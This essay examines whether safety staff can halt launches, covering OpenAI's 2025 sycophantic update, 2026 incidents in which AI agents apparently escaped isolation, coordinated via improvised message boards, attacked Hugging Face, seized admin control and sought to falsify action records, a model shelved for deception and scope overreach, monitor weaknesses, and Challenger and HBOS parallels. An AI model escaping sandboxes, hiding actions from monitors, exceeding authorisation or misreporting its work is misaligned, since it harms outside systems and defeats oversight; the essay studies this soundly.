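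The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. It dated from late March and was called GG inside the company, and Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI wasn't willing to go back further because it would have lost GG's measured gains in mathematics, science and coding. Even after the embarrassment, it gave those gains more weight than a harm it still couldn't measure properly.

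That harm may have been serious. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits and had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The April update lasted only a few days, so it can't be the only cause of these crises. One of those who died, the teenager Adam Raine, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. The Times's findings also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. But they do suggest that the testers had noticed a symptom of a larger problem, which OpenAI could have investigated sooner by following up on their comments.

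OpenAI's remedy was more precise than Google's or its own in 2024. The company promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if nobody could measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and try some new versions first with volunteers. The first promise comes close to giving the testers a veto, but the company didn't say who would decide when their concerns were serious enough to stop a launch. If that person is also responsible for the number of daily users, a future Model Behavior team could be overruled in the same way.

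OpenAI did make ChatGPT safer. GPT-5, released in August, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. Some users found it cold and missed the old model. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems and would let people choose a friendlier personality. The company also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. It had banned such conversations in 2021, after its staff debated the case of people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika, a chatbot companion.

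The link between competition and the April launch is the weakest of the three. Nobody has reported that a rival's plans determined the date or that an executive mentioned a competitor when overriding the testers. Competition mattered earlier and less visibly, when OpenAI chose to measure success partly by how often users returned, because a company that has to justify an enormous valuation needs people to keep coming back to its chatbot rather than Google's. The pressure became explicit only in October, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an attached memo was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

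## Training pauses and a cancelled release in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training, and in September OpenAI cancelled a release planned for October. These are among the clearest cases of safety findings halting work at a frontier lab. But both companies acted after an accident, and some OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble weeks earlier.

OpenAI's accident happened in July, while the company was testing how well its models could hack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got around OpenAI's attempts to isolate them from one another, and that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI didn't connect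 the attack to its models until July 20, a week after the break-in.

### What people had noticed

In February, safety experts outside OpenAI told Fortune that the company had left out safeguards its own policy required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them during heavy internal use. OpenAI answered that it needed them only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that this model hadn't shown it could. In July, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that the model behind the attack clearly had that ability (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

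The experts hadn't predicted the attack, and OpenAI may have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex. But its answer applied only until a later model could work alone for days, and the critics had identified roughly the kind of protection OpenAI lacked in July.

Inside the company, staff noticed at least three signs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on August 26:

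- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were using an internal software service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't have to stop the test.
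- On July 5, after the same service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents got out again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The June alert was one it failed to act on, because the responders understood much of what was going on and let it continue. They also seem not to have passed on what they knew. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered.

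Nobody overruled a safety officer in this case. The people who saw the problem apparently never told anyone it was a reason to stop the test. The on-call staff's advice is understandable because the test asked models to break into software, so an agent probing a network could look like a sign that the test was working. Competitive pressure adds little to this explanation, since stopping one test would have been a much smaller setback than delaying a launch.

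OpenAI learned only afterwards that agents had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during an earlier training run, and that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It made these findings by rechecking old records with monitors it had improved using what it knew about the attack, so they don't count as warnings that anyone ignored. Even before July, though, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It hadn't extended this monitoring to the hacking tests, where it had deliberately switched off other safeguards.

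OpenAI's two publications of August 26 differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. It wrote in the blog post that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could have".

No independent investigator has checked this history. Wijk and colleagues, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the period from July 7 to 13. The earlier incidents in training and the company's own response were outside their scope, so they couldn't establish who had warned whom. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though Wijk and colleagues said it had removed nothing important beyond the cuts they described. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their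 editing choices. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should establish whether the developer's planned remedies would fix the causes.

OpenAI's staff may have known more. Agents had also been leaving each other messages on a German wiki, whose moderators began deleting the pages in June. According to Fortune (2026), the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers who studied the wiki inferred that employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. If so, someone at OpenAI saw this behaviour as a reason to stop the agents, but the company didn't tell the public.

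### The pauses of August and September

After the attack, OpenAI stopped work four times in about two months:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Its stated reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, announced on the 18th | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The July attack and the abilities of its coming model Astra | Two weeks of that training, with staff moved to security and safety |
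| Until August 28 | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | It wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved and its safeguards worked | A later start |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had exploited a faulty setting to reach the internet | 11 days |
| September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | A launch planned for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |

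The length of the August pause and the August 28 restart date come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI described the August measures as a significant cost to its frontier research, without giving a figure. It presented them as company decisions and didn't name who made them. A spokesperson told Nolan that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the attack, but that doesn't show that the committee ordered the pause.

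OpenAI's rule about halting development at the Critical level arguably applied before August. Several experts told Nolan in July that the models behind the attack seemed to have reached that level. Johnson agreed but noted that the rule might not apply, because the definition requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the level. It declared a model Critical for the first time on September 1, after the August pause had ended.

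The company therefore stopped some of the work the rule might have covered, but it did so voluntarily. Under the rule, work can resume only when the company has specified the missing safeguards, and a safety officer can point to the text if it hasn't. Whoever calls a voluntary pause can also decide when to end it.

The September pause is the best evidence that OpenAI had changed. After a research model briefly got limited internet access, the company stopped training, testing and internal use of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days. In late May, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but work had continued. The two findings were similar and OpenAI had much the same competitors, so events between May and September probably explain the different response.

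As part of the changes, OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also introduced the 30-minute rule for pausing after severe alerts. On June 27, the responders had confirmed that the alert was real but saw no need to stop. If a similar alert counted as severe today, they would have to pause before debating whether they needed to. Junior staff benefit most, because they no longer have to persuade anyone that the danger justifies a pause.

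OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1, with internet access blocked during frontier training. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found new flaws, which the company says it fixed. It announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

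The day before, METR and Redwood had published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. The new rules for responders depend on those monitors, because responders can't pause an activity that never causes an alert.

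### The release OpenAI gave up

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than earlier models and could handle longer tasks with less help. But it did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and on a test of whether it reported its own actions truthfully, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that the model might start a task without asking permission or try to use outside services when this could be unsafe.

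Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it described its work to users. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," she said (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also told CNBC that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well, but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). The July attack, however, came from models that OpenAI was using internally.

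The evidence against this launch was easier to defend than testers' impressions of the flattering April 2025 update, because this time measurements showed that the new model was worse than the one it would replace. OpenAI had also promised after the 2025 episode to let deception and unreliability block a launch, and it seems to have kept that promise.

That doesn't show that Jain could have stopped the launch alone. An officer's authority becomes visible when somebody powerful wants to go ahead anyway, and the reports of this decision don't mention such a person. Jain, whose organisation had recently become part of research, may have made the decision, recommended it or just explained it to the press.

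Everyone at OpenAI had a reason to be careful because the company was under scrutiny. It had disclosed a series of incidents since July, and an experimental model had got into the database of an Australian health system. Earlier in September, Altman had endorsed a slower pace of development, and he and other executives were about to sign the White House accord on September 29, the day after the announcement. The cancelled model's two faults resembled the behaviour of the July agents, which had gone beyond their task and looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. If OpenAI had released the model and it had done something similar to a customer, the company would have had to explain why it ignored its own tests.

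OpenAI's planned stock-market listing is a weaker explanation because it could have encouraged the company either to hold back or to launch. Another accident could have reduced what investors would pay, but so could a missed launch, and a wish to impress investors may have hurried the release of o1 in 2024.

The company also had other models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the previous week, and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, earlier in the month. According to InfoCity, it expected to reuse the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training and new models, so it would still benefit from much of what it had spent. This made holding the model back much cheaper, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted to do so. The fallback version of GPT-4o was meant to do the same in 2024.

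Scrutiny probably explains most of the change since June. OpenAI could be strict about this model because it had others to sell, but that doesn't explain the training pauses, which delayed the models it hoped to sell next. Jain may have had real authority, but showing it would take a case in which OpenAI had no substitute for the model, scrutiny was low, and a competitor was about to launch.

### Anthropic's pauses

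Anthropic had a similar accident. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, its Claude models got out of cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access and entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30, nine days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

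OpenAI chose what to stop mainly by model, while Anthropic chose by type of training. Anthropic's method disrupts less training if the company knows which environments are dangerous. OpenAI's method also covers environments nobody suspects, which is useful because its agents first misbehaved during a blocked spreadsheet task, not a hacking test.

Under its policy, Anthropic need only "strongly consider" such pauses, so they depended largely on executives' judgment, as OpenAI's did. Both companies acted after their models had entered someone else's systems. As far as their accounts show, neither company withdrew a major product because of its accident. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack, for the reasonable reason that customers used it with safeguards that had been switched off for the tests.

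### Evaluators inside the labs

On September 12 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Outside testers had usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted to be an embedded evaluator, but its argument is sound because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

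Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's design. METR can then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified.

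SecureBio, a biosafety organisation, carries out narrower reviews at Anthropic and needs permission to publish them. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reported on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with a lab should do this work. If an evaluator's employer also sells the lab's products, criticising the lab could hurt that business, just as it could reduce the value of a safety officer's shares in the lab.

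OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could make evaluators less useful, because employees can tell them which records to ask for. California's SB 53 offers such employees little help, since it doesn't protect reports to evaluators.

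OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors, signed on November 16, are narrower than Altman's pledge suggested, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shows by going through the terms:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It had proposed a much broader survey, and had asked to study internal incidents like the July attack.
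- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can't make Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. All three dismissed employees regard these terms as a retreat from the pledge. thezvi agrees that they fall short of it, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes the trial will lead to something better.

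None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator with that task might have learned about the June 27 alert and asked why the test was still running. It couldn't have ordered anyone to stop, but its question would have reached people beyond the on-call staff. OpenAI and Transluce plan to start a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. This one would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

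## The Challenger launch and NASA's safety staff

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters' motors, had recommended waiting for warmer weather because the cold might keep the joints from sealing.

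Outsiders know the disputed AI launches mostly from anonymous sources and company statements. By contrast, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned the engineers, their managers and NASA's officials, and published their testimony under their names. The witnesses testified after the disaster, when they all had a reason to appear careful, but the commission could compare several accounts of the same conversation.

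### The evening before the launch

Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. At ignition the pressure slightly opened the joint, and the first ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second. Thiokol's engineers feared that a cold, stiff ring would move too slowly, and that by then the joint would have opened too far for the second ring to seal it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using cold rubber to trying to push a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

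On the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, the rings had been at about 53°F, and gas had leaked past the first ring in two joints. The forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing. Thiokol raised its concern in a call at 5:45 p.m. with the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

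A longer teleconference began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't and had been trying to get more data since October. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot.

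Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, replied that Thiokol's data didn't change the existing case for flying. He objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules, and said a 53-degree limit might delay the launch until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. He later explained that he was appalled by Thiokol's interpretation of some of the data.

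Mulloy's objection to the rule had some merit. The O-rings might have worked at temperatures below that of the coldest previous flight, and a rule would affect every later winter launch. But NASA could have postponed this one launch and argued about the rule afterwards. A safety officer who justifies a single delay with a general threshold is open to the same objection.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again. Thompson used a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly used photographs of the soot, and each gave up when he felt nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly,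 no engineer spoke in favour of launching before or after the private discussion.

At about 11 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, read out the new recommendation. The managers now considered the temperature data inconclusive. They believed the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and the second would seal the joint if the first didn't. Yet since 1982 NASA had classified this joint as having no reliable backup. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its line during the private discussion, so the NASA officials hadn't heard its engineers object again.

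### A veto that Thiokol gave up

Thiokol could in effect have stopped the launch that evening. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over its objection, and Lovingood had told Reinartz that NASA shouldn't launch if Thiokol persisted. But Thiokol withdrew its objection. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer, though Mason testified that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. A safety officer at an AI lab depends on one employer much as Thiokol depended on NASA, although no single customer has this kind of influence over a large lab.

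Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after his company had changed its position. NASA officials told him it wasn't his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. Around 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in bad weather, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the people responsible for the boosters had settled the issue and that no launch rule had been broken.

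At about 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold but that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers opposed it. The launch director, Gene Thomas, said that NASA wouldn't have launched with the full information, though that is easy to say in hindsight. Still, Lucas hadn't heard how Thiokol's managers had come to agree, so he had no obvious reason to ask more questions.

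### Proving that a launch is unsafe

Before a shuttle flight, contractors normally had to convince NASA that their equipment was ready. Lund testified that Thiokol had instead tried that evening to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and had failed. He realised only days later that the roles had switched, though Boisjoly had felt it during the call.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, saw that the engineers couldn't have proved in advance that the launch would end badly, because they were warning of a risk rather than a certainty. Five of the joints they were worried about held during the launch, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

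Some participants deny that the burden of proof moved. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) quote the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell, to whom the call seemed very much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. They reply that NASA was about to fire the boosters below their certified limit of 40°F. They argue that it is hard to see how officials could have thought the shuttle ready unless they assumed it would succeed as long as nobody could show it would fail.

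Boisjoly had his own reputation to defend, but the argument about the 40-degree limit doesn't depend on his memory. McDonald raised the limit that night, and Mulloy answered that it applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald found this absurd, because so much propellant would barely cool during several hours of extreme cold, however cold the rings became. The limit helped the engineers less than a clear written rule would have, because the project's manager could interpret it himself.

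### The temperature data

According to the Presidential Commission, the managers compared the temperatures only of flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. There were seven of these, between 53 and 75°F, and the warmest had more damaged rings than most of the others, so temperature seemed not to matter. But the managers had left out the flights without damage. Adding them changes the picture, as the data in Simonoff (1999) show:

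| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 75°F | 14 | 3 |
| 76 to 81°F | 5 | 0 |

The commission counted one more undamaged flight, which doesn't change the pattern. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. Choosing the four coldest flights after seeing the results makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, but even a rough version of this calculation should have worried anyone planning to launch at 31°F.

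Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the introduction to a 1989 analysis of these flights by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an event change with another quantity. If *p* is the chance that a ring suffers damage at temperature *t*, the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

where the past flights determine *a* and *b*. A negative *b* means that damage becomes less likely as the joint gets warmer. Going from damage to disaster took further assumptions, because no joint had yet failed completely, and 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch. The three statisticians put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced their estimate to 2% or more.

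On these figures, waiting would have cut the risk to the crew by about 11 percentage points. But a launch with a 13% chance of disaster still succeeds 87% of the time, so officials who stop a launch only when someone proves that it will fail will accept that risk. They would reject it if they required good evidence that the launch was safe.

The engineers may not deserve much blame for the missing flights. The design expert Edward Tufte argued that a single clear chart from them would have prevented the launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers didn't know the temperature at every earlier launch, although they had tried to find out. It is also unclear whether anyone showed the misleading comparison as a chart. The three statisticians write that these data played an important part in the teleconference, but hardly any of Thiokol's 13 charts related temperature to damage.

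IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to estimating the probability of accidents, and quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything". Officials demanded numbers from Boisjoly even though the agency had resisted the methods for producing them.

An AI safety officer who has to prove that a new model is dangerous would have an even harder job than Boisjoly did, because the officer would usually have less evidence. The O-ring was a physical part whose job everyone understood, and engineers could measure its erosion after a flight in thousandths of an inch. An AI lab rarely has 23 comparable launches to learn from, and its staff may disagree about what counts as damage.

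### The silent safety programme

NASA employed people to notice patterns like this. The Presidential Commission was surprised to realise, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned them. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and there was none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. The commission's chapter on what it called the silent safety program found weaknesses at each of the main centres:

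| Location | Position of the safety staff |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | The chief engineer was responsible for safety across NASA and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth. |
| Johnson, which managed the whole programme | The staff was large but lacked expertise in Marshall's equipment, which included the boosters. |
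| Kennedy, the launch site | Most safety offices answered to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. |
| Marshall | The head of reliability and quality answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle equipment. |

Inviting safety staff to the teleconference might not have helped much. Hardy was Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, so a safety representative from Marshall would have had to contradict the second most senior person in their reporting line. Safety staff could have made more difference in the two years before the launch. From the tenth flight on, more than half the missions had some damage to these joints, but nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality, admitted that anyone who had assembled the data properly would have seen the trend at once.

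The safety staff had also made it harder for others to learn of problems. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson proposed dropping the requirement that Marshall report most of its safety problems to the programme's central managers, and they agreed. He later said the old requirements weren't productive once the shuttle was in regular service. NASA reduced several of its safety offices for much the same reason, even though more flights meant more problems to follow up.

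Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system recorded the O-ring problem as closed. Thiokol had requested the closure while it was still looking for a solution. Russell told the commission that he had drafted the request because he was asked to, and that he understood that James Kingsbury, the director of science and engineering, wanted old problems off the list. Kingsbury, who also oversaw the quality staff, had called for urgent work on the seals in September, so he probably wanted to tidy the list, not hide the danger. Mulloy testified that he had refused to close the problem and that the quality staff had entered the closure by mistake. Because of that entry, the quality staff didn't raise the problem at the final readiness review.

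The commission thought that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. That is plausible, because its staff could have shown senior managers the trend months earlier, when NASA could have investigated without delaying a countdown. It is less plausible that the safety organisation NASA actually had could have changed the decision on the evening before the launch.

### Schedule pressure and the habit of surviving

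The commission described unrelenting pressure from an accelerating flight schedule. Mulloy's remark about April suggests he had the schedule in mind, and Boisjoly thought Thiokol's managers were under a lot of pressure to launch. This pressure came from NASA's timetable and Thiokol's wish to keep its customer happy. The case therefore shows how a deadline can affect a safety judgment, but since no rival was about to launch its own shuttle, it gives only indirect evidence about competition between companies.

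The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the decision differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that the managers had followed NASA's rules and hadn't knowingly traded safety for the schedule. They launched because repeated flights had survived O-ring damage, and the damage had come to look acceptable to them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal because nothing terrible has followed. In her account, the schedule mattered because it had shaped how people at NASA thought about risk.

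The joint's designers had expected no erosion. Once erosion appeared, reviewers accepted the possibility of losing 0.090 inches of a ring, because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches cut away, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a related joint lost 0.171 inches, although the latest analysis had predicted at most 0.070. NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal reason not to fly, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which players who survive a round come to believe they can lower their standards a little.

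The warnings also became weaker as they passed up the organisation. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effect of low temperatures. Headquarters received a one-page version that described the risk as acceptable and didn't mention temperature.

Vaughan's explanation accounts better than schedule pressure for these earlier decisions, which were made in routine reviews with no countdown under way. It is less convincing on whether the managers followed the rules. The commission found that Marshall had broken a rule requiring project offices to tell the programme's central managers about launch constraints. Schedule pressure also helps explain why NASA's officials challenged the advice to wait much more forcefully than the advice to launch. The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A safety officer may be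 able to embarrass an executive who knows he is cutting corners, but will find it much harder to move one who sincerely believes that a long run of successes has shown the risk to be small.

### Columbia and the independent authority

The shuttle flew 87 more missions before NASA lost another crew. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of foam insulation had hit its wing during the launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The engineers who worried about the wing had to prove it was damaged, just as Thiokol's engineers had to prove in 1986 that the joint would fail.

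NASA created a new safety office at headquarters after Challenger. In its first briefings to the Columbia investigators, NASA described a culture in which any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* concluded that this description "did not reflect reality". Safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence. The long run of successful flights suggests that the reforms may have done some good, but they hadn't given safety staff the independence that the Challenger commission wanted. NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% during the 1990s, according to Warwick, who covered the inquiry for FlightGlobal.

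Funding was a large part of the problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for their money, so a programme manager who disliked their questions could cut their funding. Its *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Only the new authority would grant waivers of technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently check whether a shuttle was ready to launch.

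In 1985 such an authority could have stopped Mulloy from waiving the launch constraint on his own project, and stopped anyone at Marshall from deciding that O-ring erosion wasn't an anomaly and leaving it out of the reports to senior managers. It would have had more power than an adviser, because the programme would have needed its agreement to depart from a standard. The board also wanted a separate safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level, according to the summary published by Spaceflight Now.

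Funding from headquarters has a weakness too, since the people there also want launches and can cut budgets. In an AI lab, the problem would be worse if the money came from the chief executive, who often decides the launch date. A closer equivalent would be a safety officer whose budget the board sets and who alone can grant exceptions to the lab's frontier safety policy.

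## Bank risk officers before the 2008 crisis

The shuttle accidents show how managers can discount a warning, but two accidents are too few to show whether a more powerful safety officer usually changes what an organisation does. Banks offer better evidence because there are hundreds of them, they gave their risk officers very different amounts of authority, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at about the same time. Listed banks also publish their losses.

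### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore, a barrister, headed regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS from 2002 to 2005. He checked that executives followed the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's regulator, and reported to the chief financial officer, Mike Ellis, according to the Risk.net article *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*. In a memorandum to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, which the risk-management firm Kamakura reprinted, Moore wrote that he had told the board that the bank should slow down and that its sales culture was significantly out of balance with its systems and controls. He claimed that the chief financial officer had kept his advice to slow down from being properly recorded in the minutes.

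Moore says that James Crosby, the chief executive, fired him in November 2004. According to the journalist Ian Fraser, Moore had already presented the audit committee and the board with research concluding that the bank's business model was fundamentally flawed. Crosby said the job had become redundant. Moore told The Herald that this was impossible because the regulator required banks to fill the post. HBOS said in 2009 that the accountancy firm KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor and so not entirely independent, had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them.

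By then Lloyds had taken over HBOS in an emergency, and the merged group had received £17 billion of public money, The Independent reported. Crosby had become deputy chairman of the FSA, and he resigned after Moore's accusations became public. Four years later, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards estimated in *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management and the Board”* (2013) that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent even without its funding problems.

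That finding supports Moore's claim that HBOS was growing too fast. It doesn't establish why he lost his job, and a complaint about sales culture isn't obviously a prediction of bad loans to companies. But he lost his job despite having a chance to address the board in person and a post that the regulator required, advantages that many safety officers would like. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that he later told the commission that risk staff had to pass their concerns to executives who were responsible for growth and might not act on a concern that could slow it.

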